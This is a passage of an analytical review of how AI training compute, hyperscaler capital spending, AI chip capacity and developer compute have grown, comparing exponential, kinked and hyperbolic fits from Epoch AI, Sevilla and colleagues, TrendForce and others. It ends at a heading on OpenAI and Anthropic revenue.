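AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's series, came near the end, where a single point has the most influence on the slope. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put the compute of one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times that of the 2012 model that popularised deep learning. OpenAI had already reported a 300,000-fold increase by 2017, and Lohn and Musser concluded that developers could not keep up the growth rate in OpenAI's series for long.

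Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems from 1952 to early 2022. Each had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and pass a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. For systems released since 2020, they relied on their own judgement of importance. They dropped a few systems with unusually little compute and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each period. They computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap that also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

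Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months afterwards. They chose 2010 as the break date because researchers were by then training large models on graphics chips and deep networks had begun to win competitions. They did not search for the date, but starting the second period in 2012 instead barely changed the result.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also proposed a separate trend of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. The training compute of these models doubled about every 10 months. Sevilla et al. first picked the models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They say they are not confident in the distinction between these models and the rest.

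In their comparison with OpenAI, the doubling time for all models was 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero and 4.5 months from AlphaZero to early 2022, but 5.7 months over the whole period. Growth was slower overall than in either part because two separately fitted lines do not have to meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A single line fitted to the whole period is flatter because it has to span this 20-fold drop. An analyst who splits a series should therefore check the jump in level as well as the two slopes.

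*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) included only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. An exponential with a kink, after which growth slows, fit better than a straight line by 32 BIC points. Lohn thought diminishing returns to larger models were the likely cause of the slowdown, but a fit to compute alone cannot establish that.

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 training compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 analysis. It recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as 4–5x a year for both notable and frontier models.

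| Analysis | Period | Models | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2017 | 15 well-known systems with high compute | line through logs | 11.5x a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2009 | 19 milestone systems | line through logs, bootstrap | 1.5x a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–early 2022 | 98 milestone systems | same | 4.4x a year |
| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015–early 2022 | 16 large-scale systems | same | 2.3x a year |
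| Lohn | up to 2023 | at least 10% of the previous record | straight against kinked line | slowdown |
| Epoch AI | 2010–May 2024 | 333 notable models | four curves, bootstrap | 4.1x a year |
| Epoch AI | 2018–May 2024 | running top ten without two AlphaGo systems | kinked exponential | 4.2x a year |

### Epoch AI's comparison of four curves

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential and a hyperbola to the training compute of several sets of AI models. The table gives each curve's BIC score minus that of the simple exponential, so a negative number favours the more complicated curve. The percentage is the share of 1,000 bootstrap samples in which that curve beat the simple exponential.

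| Models | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | +6.2 (42%) | +9.5 (46%) | +2.7 (24%) |
| Running top ten | −37.9 (100%) | −44.2 (100%) | +36.7 (0%) |
| Running top ten, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | −20.9 (100%) | −19.2 (100%) | +39.1 (0%) |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | +10.5 (23%) | +12.1 (35%) | +10.5 (0%) |
| Running top ten of language models | −14.9 (98%) | −15.5 (98%) | +18.7 (0%) |
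| Google DeepMind's largest models | −26.1 (100%) | −33.7 (100%) | +7.8 (0%) |

Epoch also used ten-fold cross-validation. Here are the average squared errors in the logs for models left out of the fit.

| Models | Simple | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 3.27 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Running top ten | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Running top ten, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
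| Notable language models since June 2017 | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.05 |
| Running top ten of language models | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.42 |

For all notable models, the evidence against a hyperbola is weak. The hyperbola's BIC was only 2.7 points worse than the exponential's, and that includes a 5.8-point penalty for its extra constant, based on 333 observations. Without the penalty, the hyperbola fitted about 3.1 points better. That improvement falls short of the usual 3.84 threshold, but the hyperbola also did slightly better in cross-validation. The 24% is the share of resamples in which the hyperbola fitted well enough to outweigh the penalty, not the probability that growth is hyperbolic.

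A break is also hard to rule out in the notable series. Epoch's published significance tests imply that it penalized both broken curves for one more constant than a plain count would give. A plain count would lower each of their scores by 5.8 points and leave the kinked exponential almost level with the simple one. The stricter penalty is defensible because Epoch searched for the break date, but the simple exponential's advantage depends partly on how the constants are counted.

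The results are much clearer for the frontier, measured by the running top ten. The hyperbola did not fit best in any bootstrap sample, and both curves with a break around 2018 fit better than the simple exponential in every one. The series bends downwards on a log plot, so no curve that bends upwards can fit it well.

The hyperbola scored 36.7 points worse than the exponential, a larger gap than expected. A hyperbola with a distant enough singularity is practically an exponential, so it should never score worse by much more than the penalty for one extra constant, which is below 5.8 points for the top ten. The larger gap suggests that Epoch's procedure restricted the hyperbola's constants or stopped before finding the best fit. The result is still good evidence against a hyperbola with a singularity soon, but converting the 36.7 points into odds would be a mistake.

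None of the four candidate curves Epoch compared slows down smoothly, so the strong preference for one with a slowdown around 2018 does not show that the change was abrupt. Frontier compute grew by 6.9x a year before June 2020 and by 4.2x a year after 2018. Treating these overlapping periods as two points on a smooth curve gives a growth exponent p of roughly 0.97, which means each doubling takes about 2% longer than the last.

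A kinked exponential and that smooth curve would be hard to tell apart for some time. If both are growing at 4.2x a year today, the kinked exponential multiplies compute by 74 over three years and the smooth curve by 57. After ten years they differ by a factor of about 11. Epoch could have tested the smooth curve by fitting the growth equation with p free to fall below 1.

### AlphaGo and the rise of language models

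AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero account for part of the apparent slowdown. Their very high training compute in 2017 steepens the trend before them and flattens it afterward. When Epoch AI left them out, the kinked exponential's advantage in the top ten fell from 37.9 to 20.9 points. Epoch justified the exclusion by noting that simulated games used most of the two systems' training compute.

Sevilla and colleagues report Lyzhov's comparison, in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-3 used almost 480 times as much, because the figure for AlphaGo Zero is about 300 times lower. OpenAI estimated that compute increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but the increase in Epoch AI's table is only about 1,400-fold.

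The slowdown still appears after the revision, but it starts earlier. The table below divides the training compute record in Epoch's later list at three record-setting models. The first period starts with a Google image model and ends with Google's translation system GNMT.

| Period | Record at the start and end, FLOP | Average growth |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012–September 2016 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ to 6.6 × 10²¹ | 9.1x a year |
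| September 2016–May 2020 | 6.6 × 10²¹ to 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9x a year |
| May 2020–July 2025 | 3.1 × 10²³ to 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.2x a year |

From late September 2016 to mid-September 2019, the training compute record rose by only about a third. It then rose about 36-fold in eight months, ending with GPT-3. The stall Lyzhov described also appears in the revised figures, but there it began a year earlier and had ended by 2020.

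Epoch suggested that before 2018 developers were using only a small part of the computing power available to them and could scale up quickly. Runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. This would explain why growth slowed even if developers remained just as interested in larger models, though Epoch was not confident in this explanation.

Language models initially used far less training compute than the largest AI systems, but caught up around 2020. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the top ten language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year after mid-2020.

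OpenAI's GPT models show the catch-up clearly. The growth rates below come from the dates and estimates in Epoch AI's later table.

| Step | Time between releases | Increase in compute | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 8 months | 106-fold | over 700x a year |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 months | 163-fold | 53x a year |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 68-fold | 4.5x a year |

GPT-1 used about 1/480 of the compute of the largest model at the time, so OpenAI could increase its training compute enormously just by catching up. GPT-3 set the record, and after that OpenAI's compute could grow only as fast as the company could raise the record. Lohn read the lengthening gaps between GPT models as a sign that scaling was slowing down, but the end of this catch-up could also explain them. Extending the trend from the first two steps between GPT models would have produced an implausibly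 fast forecast, while fitting a smooth slowdown to all three steps would probably have predicted too little growth.

Catching up can also make the notable series appear to grow faster than any developer's long-run trend. Language models raised the average as they took up more of the database and moved from the bottom of the compute range to the top, but this adds to growth only while the shift lasts.

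### The break around 2010

Growth in training compute looks super-exponential from 1950, roughly exponential from 2010, and slowing from 2010 if only the largest models (the top ten) are counted. Each description is correct for the data it covers. Growth rose from about 1.5x a year to more than 4x around 2010, so any single curve through the whole record must bend upwards. The data after 2010 cover only the faster period. Growth in the top ten slows because that series includes an early burst of scaling that ended between 2016 and 2018.

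A hyperbola fitted to the whole record would spread the jump around 2010 over many decades. A rough calculation shows what this does to the singularity date. Sevilla and colleagues' growth rates, in logs, are 0.39 a year before 2010 and 1.49 a year afterwards. The geometric midpoints of the two periods are about 2.4 × 10⁹ and 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Regressing the log growth rate on the log level, as described earlier, gives

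p − 1 = ln(1.49/0.39) / ln(7.7 × 10¹⁸ / 2.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.06

The singularity then comes 1/(0.06 × 1.49), or about 11, years after the middle of the second period, which puts it in early 2027.

Growth within the second period contradicts that hyperbola. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute grew 4.8x a year in 2010–2016 and 3.5x a year in 2016–2022, whereas the hyperbola implies growth rising from about 2.6x a year in 2010 to about 27x in early 2022. Epoch AI measured growth of 4.4x a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, but the hyperbola implies about 80x a year for that period.

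The growth rate of training compute jumped around 2010 and has been flat since. This makes a kinked exponential much more plausible than the smooth acceleration that Epoch suggested as a possibility. The growth rate could jump again, but the curve can't be used to predict when.

### Chips, clusters and training time

Training compute has grown since 2018 mainly because chips got faster, runs used more chips and runs lasted longer. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential to each trend.

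| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x |

The growth rates of the three components multiply to 3.65x a year, less than the direct estimate, because developers do not disclose all three for every model. For models with complete information, the product grew 4.27x a year, close to the direct estimate. On a log scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the rest. Developers may also have used their chips more efficiently. Epoch had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and these suggest that utilisation improved by about 1.1x a year.

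The breakdown helps an analyst judge how long the exponential can last, because a curve fitted to total compute would not show the limits of its components in advance. Training time has the nearest limit. At 1.53x a year, a 100-day run becomes a year-long run in about three years. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow by only about 2.4x a year.

### Faster-than-exponential hardware

The evidence for super-exponential growth is stronger for hardware price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, than for training compute. Nagy and colleagues reported in 2011 that price-performance had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, extended a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil to cover 1900 to 2023 and described the trend with a double exponential. The doubling time on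 this curve was about 0.93 years by 2023, whereas recent studies had found two to three years. Computing would become about 10 times cheaper by 2030 under an exponential trend and about 1,000 times cheaper under the double exponential.

The post argues that studies of recent decades cover only one technology, such as graphics chips, which improves quickly and then slows. Over a century, new technologies replaced old ones often enough for the overall trend to accelerate. The historical argument is reasonable, but the curve is fitted by eye, and the forecast depends on a successor to today's chips arriving on time.

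A commenter who used to design chips pointed to evidence of a slowdown. In figures from Wikipedia, a 100-fold improvement took six years from 1997, the next took nine and the third took eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from about 0.9 to 1.7 years, which corresponds to a p of about 0.93. These are only three intervals, but they cover the years when the double exponential should have been easiest to see.

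The type of calculation being counted has also changed. Chips now do much of their AI work with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which take less circuitry than the 32-bit numbers common in older comparisons. Nvidia's H100 chip performs twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a series that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit figures shows an extra doubling even if the chip is the same.

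Even a real acceleration in price-performance would have a limited effect on the growth of training compute. Cottier and colleagues assumed that price-performance improves 1.38x a year, which accounts for less than a quarter of 4x annual compute growth on a log scale. If price-performance improved twice as fast, or about 1.9x a year, and spending grew as before, compute would grow 5.5x a year instead of 4x.

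### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

To check its growth estimate, Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and calculated how much training compute later models should have used. The table adds the same calculation for Grok 4, which xAI released after Epoch's analysis.

| Model | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
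| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The close match for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra is not a forecast, because Epoch had used both models to estimate the growth rate. Epoch therefore repeated the exercise with data from before GPT-3's release. In that data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Those rates give a range of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The range contains the later estimate of the model's training compute but is too wide to be much of a test of the method.

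Grok 4 is a better test because Epoch recommended a growth rate of 4–5x per year before the model was released. Grok 4 fits the trend, but the fit depends partly on the date chosen. In January 2025, the fourfold trend already implied a record of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the actual record was still Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵. Forecasts of the record can therefore be wrong by a factor of four even when the long-run rate is right.

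### Missing estimates since 2025

Epoch AI's later fit covers 428 notable models released between 2010 and September 2025. The headline growth rate is 4.4x a year, while the detailed results give 4.7x (90% interval 4.3x to 5.2x). Both are slightly above the 2024 estimate of 4.1x, but the database had changed as well as grown, so the difference is not good evidence of acceleration.

In 2025 the list becomes much less informative about the frontier. It has no compute estimates for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4, and it ends a year before the models of late 2026. The only new records after December 2023 are xAI's Grok 3 and then Grok 4. Without xAI's models, the record would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, set by GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5 would be 3.9x a year.

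GPT-5 reportedly used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, this was the first drop between successive flagship models in OpenAI's series, which began with GPT-1. It would be evidence against steady growth in the compute used for flagships' final training runs. OpenAI's total compute use may still have grown, because a company can shift computing power to experiments or to serving customers, neither of which counts towards the final run.

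Leaving out models with no compute estimate distorts the average unless the missing models resemble the rest, and in 2025 they did not. Companies that publish their models' weights tend to disclose enough for an estimate, and several of the best-known open models that year, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, used around 3–4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of Grok 4's total. If more of the closed models are left out, the average falls even when every developer keeps increasing its training compute.

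Recent growth can be badly underestimated when the largest models have no public compute estimates. Suppose frontier training compute grows fourfold a year for two years, but by the end the largest model with a public estimate used only a tenth as much compute as the true largest. Measured growth falls from 4x to about 1.3x a year. Over ten years, the same gap would lower it only to about 3.2x, so a long-run fit can look reasonable even when its most recent segment is badly wrong.

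An analyst can do better than drop the missing models. If a report says only that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, the model can enter the fit as an upper bound, a method called censored regression. For a model with a known value, the likelihood contains the probability density at that value. For a model with only an upper bound c, it contains the probability of being anywhere below the bound:

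Φ((ln c − a − gt)/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a + gt is the fitted trend in logs, and s is the typical scatter around it. A lower bound uses 1 − Φ instead. For models with neither an estimate nor a bound, the analyst can repeat the fit with low and high guesses and report both slopes.

Chip sales are a partial check on estimates of training compute, since they do not depend on what developers disclose about individual models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster for a while if runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips. The sales figures therefore make a collapse in training compute unlikely, but they cannot show whether compute for the largest runs is now growing at 3x or 5x a year.

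## Investment and installed computing capacity

Larger training runs need more chips, and companies usually pay for them months or years before a run starts. Spending on AI infrastructure has grown by a larger percentage each year since 2023, which looks super-exponential. The computing power this spending buys has not accelerated in the same way, partly because prices have risen.

### Capital expenditure since 2020

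Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The companies define capital expenditure differently when they talk to investors. Microsoft includes new finance leases, which work much like purchases, while Alphabet and Oracle include only cash payments. Epoch AI therefore counted both cash payments and new finance leases for all five companies, using their regulatory filings. An exponential fitted to this spending over the 11 quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 grows 72% a year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%.

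The yearly totals below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Vanguard does not name the companies, but its totals for 2022 and 2025 are within about 1% of those in Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*, so Vanguard's figures are very probably cash payments by the same five companies.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change | Log growth |
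|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | 0.30 |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | 0.19 |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | −0.03 |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | 0.45 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | 0.55 |
| 2026, partly estimated | $777 billion | +87% | 0.62 |
| 2027, analysts' forecast | about $1,100 billion | +42% | 0.35 |

A Barron's analysis published by Mint gives a slightly higher total of $799 billion for 2026. The five companies spent $330 billion in the first half of the year, and analysts expected them to spend another $469 billion in the second.

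Log growth rose in both 2025 and 2026, so the series bends upwards after 2023. How sharply it bends depends on the year the fit starts. The next table shows a straight line fitted to the logs and a hyperbola fitted to the same totals. All fits end in 2026.

| First year of the fit | Average growth | Hyperbola's growth exponent p | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38% a year | 1.9 | 2027 |
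| 2021 | 42% a year | 2.0 | 2027 |
| 2022 | 52% a year | 1.9 | 2027 |
| 2023 | 72% a year | 1.3 | 2031 |
| 2024 | 80% a year | 1.2 | 2032 |

Every starting year gives a p above 1, but moving the start from 2022 to 2023 delays the fitted singularity by about four years. Spending fell slightly in 2023, and a hyperbola must bend very sharply to fit both the dip and the later boom. A kinked exponential describes the longer series more naturally, with growth of about 17% a year up to 2023 and 72% afterwards. The fit that starts in 2024 has three points and three constants, so it would match any accelerating series perfectly.

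Even the acceleration since 2023 could be due to chance. The yearly log growth rates since 2020 have a standard deviation of about 0.24. If they vary independently around a constant average, the difference between any two of them has a standard error of about 0.34. The log growth rate rose by only 0.18 from 2024 to 2026.

If AI spending grew exponentially, a constant amount of other spending would also make the total's growth rate rise over time. The companies do not report how much of their capital expenditure goes to AI, and Amazon's includes warehouses. If $76 billion a year has nothing to do with AI, the rest grows 2.12x in 2024, 2.06x in 2025 and 2.06x in 2026, which is almost exactly exponential. The $76 billion was chosen to produce this result, but it is plausible, since the companies spent $97 billion in 2020, before the boom in generative AI.

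Adding companies together has a similar but weaker effect. From 2022 to 2025, Oracle's spending rose 431%, Microsoft's 236% and Alphabet's 190%, according to Compare the Cloud. Even if each company grew at its own constant rate, total spending would accelerate because the fastest growers would make up a rising share of it. The total's growth rate would rise each year by the size-weighted variance of the companies' rates. If those rates typically differ from the average by 0.1, that rise is 0.01 a year, compared with about 0.09 a year in the data.

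These explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. Growth of 72% gives about $1.3 trillion, the exponential with a fixed $76 billion gives about $1.5 trillion, and the hyperbola fitted from 2023 gives about $1.7 trillion.

### Dearer components

The highest recent estimates come from the market research firm TrendForce, which also counts the four Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October 2026 it forecast that the nine companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

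TrendForce had previously expected growth of 50% in 2027. 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%* attributes the increase to higher server prices, component shortages that push up quotes, and suppliers demanding payment in advance. None of these means the companies will install more computing power. Advance payments also bring forward spending from later years, which steepens the curve now and flattens it afterwards.

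TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in spending, or 13%, to higher component costs. If the same share applied to all five hyperscalers, their 2026 spending without the price increases would be about $675 billion. Growth would then slow from 73% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, instead of accelerating. This is weak evidence because it applies one company's estimate from the spring to all five.

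TrendForce's later estimates, in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), imply a much larger effect. TrendForce expected contract prices for server memory to rise by about 270% during 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. It estimated that memory and flash storage would make up 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total capital expenditure grew by 50% in 2027, as then forecast, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%.

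The 68% figure is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's October forecasts. It would put memory and storage at about $1 trillion of the $1.5 trillion, or roughly 90% of the forecast value of all servers sold worldwide in 2027. That would leave too little for processors, even allowing for storage sold outside servers. The October server forecasts are a better guide. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers sold to rise by about 92% in 2027 and the number shipped by about 36%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. Part of that increase is due to more powerful machines and part to more expensive components.

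TrendForce's growth rate for 2026 may also mix two definitions of spending. TrendForce describes Microsoft's $190 billion as growth of about 130%, which implies that the company spent about $83 billion in 2025. That matches Microsoft's cash payments that year, but Microsoft's forecasts normally include finance leases as well. Every $10 billion missing from the nine companies' 2025 total raises their combined growth rate, which TrendForce puts at 106%, by about four percentage points.

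### Forecasts that were too low

TrendForce's first forecast in this series, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), implied growth of 24% for 2026. The firm raised the figure in *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), again in *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026), and three more times by October. An August forecast of 98% growth came between the last two in the table.

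| Date of forecast | Spending in 2026 | Growth over 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over $520 billion | 24% | 8 |
| November 2025 | over $600 billion | 40% | 8 |
| February 2026 | over $710 billion | 61% | 8 |
| May 2026 | $830 billion | 79% | 9 |
| October 2026 | $957 billion | 106% | 9 |

The total has included ByteDance since May, but this explains little of the increase. The growth rates imply 2025 spending of about $440 billion for the eight companies and $465 billion for the nine.

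Stock analysts made the same mistake. Barron's found that their average forecasts for the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the 2027 fiscal year had risen by 183% from the initial estimates, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's forecast rose by 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion. Forecasts rose by 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. The 183% is an unweighted average, so Oracle counts as much as Amazon.

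A plain exponential did better at predicting hyperscalers' capital spending. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* extrapolated from data up to 2025 to spending of $770 billion in 2026, while companies and analysts were predicting slower growth. The latest estimates for 2026, $777 billion and $799 billion, are close to that figure. Epoch's measure also includes finance leases, so the total on that measure will probably be somewhat higher than these estimates.

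Repeated underestimates show that forecasters assumed too little growth, but not that growth is super-exponential. Suppose spending grows by 70% a year and analysts always assume 20%. Their forecasts for one year ahead will need to rise by 42%, those for two years ahead by 101%, and those for three years ahead by 184%. They would have to make the same large percentage revisions every year, even though the growth rate never changed.

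A better test of acceleration compares log errors at the same forecasting distance. These errors stay constant if growth is exponential and analysts keep assuming the same lower rate, but they increase from year to year if growth steadily accelerates. The jump from 33% to 183% suggests that spending growth has risen relative to analysts' assumptions. But a single rise in the growth rate around 2023 or the unexpected increase in component prices would also produce such a jump.

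The consensus figures in Vanguard's chart level off after 2027, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. These forecasts have recently been too low, so the plateau is poor evidence that investment will stop growing. Scaling every forecast up to correct for this bias would also be risky, because the recent errors all come from a boom and the forecasts may be too high when it ends.

### Supercomputers and chips

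Data in physical units avoid the problem of prices. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They estimate that these systems hold 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. They fitted exponentials to the 57 systems that were among the ten most powerful when they began operating.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
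|---|---|
| Computing performance | 2.5x (90% interval 2.4x–2.7x) |
| Number of chips | 1.6x (1.5x–1.8x) |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x (1.5x–1.7x) |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x |
| Power needed | 2.0x |

The starting year also affects the measured growth rate. Summit, a US government machine, led the ranking in January 2019, and xAI's Colossus led it in March 2025 with more than 50 times the performance. The top system's performance grew only about 1.9x a year, compared with 2.5x in the fitted trend, because Summit was far ahead of most of its rivals. Pilz and colleagues also found several systems from 2017 and 2018 well above their trend, but left them out because their data for those years were too sparse. They say that including earlier systems would probably lower the growth in chip numbers.

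If the trends Pilz and colleagues identified continued to June 2030, the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They expected power to be the main obstacle.

More recently, the largest site has grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. This is not clear evidence of acceleration, because the figure tracks the record rather than the top ten and covers a short period that starts just as Colossus opened. It also measures whole data centres, whose capacity can grow when companies concentrate more of their chips in one place without buying more in total.

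Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of all AI chips sold has grown 2.5x per year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips goes on sale.

The total stock has grown faster than that, at about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published by The Decoder in January 2026, reported an estimate that the stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). The stock has grown faster because its growth slows only gradually after growth in additions slows. If additions had grown 6x a year until the start of 2024 and 2.5x a year after that, the stock would have grown 3.9x in 2024 and 2.9x in 2025, and would grow 2.6x in 2026. This fits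 Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025. The stock's gradual slowdown is therefore compatible with a single break in the growth rate of chip sales.

Growth rates for spending and new chip capacity have moved in different directions. In 2025, new computing capacity grew 2.7x while the hyperscalers' spending grew 1.73x, so new capacity per dollar improved by roughly 1.6x. If capacity additions grow 2.5x in 2026 and spending grows 1.87x, the improvement falls to about 1.3x. The comparison is rough because the hyperscalers also pay for buildings and other companies also buy chips, but the smaller improvement is consistent with some of the extra spending going toward higher prices.

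Counting operations per second can also miss improvements in what chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6x. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which can limit how fast a model runs.

### Developers' own research compute

Developers' spending on training has grown faster than the hyperscalers' investment. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of frontier training runs grows 2.4x a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $40 million for GPT-4 in early 2023 to about $1.3 billion in early 2027. A series for all research compute also includes experiments, so it depends less on how a company divides its chips between experiments and final runs.

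*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reconstructs such a series for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. It takes spending from the company's non-profit tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converts dollars into FLOP using assumptions about chip types, prices and utilisation. The result is roughly a straight line on a log plot, though a yearly series over that period has at most eight points. The text gives no growth rate but describes the slope as nearly the same as that of METR's time horizons, which doubled every seven months. At that rate, compute would have grown about 3.3x a year.

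A straight-line fit cannot rule out moderate curvature, because there are so few points and the conversion involves guesswork. The treatment of 2022 could hide some of that curvature. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent nothing that year on running models for customers, although it was already selling access to them. If this assumption makes the 2022 figure too high, growth was slower before 2022 and faster afterwards than the series shows.

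The purpose of the series was to estimate how a slowdown in compute would affect time horizons. In the paper's model, a system's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need compute. Over time, this makes the growth rate of the horizon proportional to the growth rate of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

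In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving compute growth also halves growth in time horizons. The model assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms, so it rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips. In a version that adds human researchers as a separate input, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%.

The historical series are no test of this relationship, because any two exponentials have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the algorithms were nearly the same within each family. On log scales, time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider this evidence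 decisive.

The projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On this path, AI systems reach a horizon of one working month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as results from the largest models in the two families suggested, the delays become longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

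The historical data follow an exponential trend, and the projected slowdown around 2028 comes from OpenAI's spending plan. Such plans have changed quickly. Alphabet raised the top of its planned spending range for 2026 from $185 billion to $190 billion and then to $205 billion. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI has raised its spending plans since September 2025, the slowdown would come later or be milder, and the delays would be shorter.

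## OpenAI and Anthropic revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic expect to pay for much of their future compute out of revenue, so a forecast of their compute depends partly on a forecast of their revenue. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, as You and Bye point out, and both developers are growing far faster than that. But the public record is so short that one new quarter of data can change the fitted curve from a hyperbola to an exponential.

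### Predicting when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

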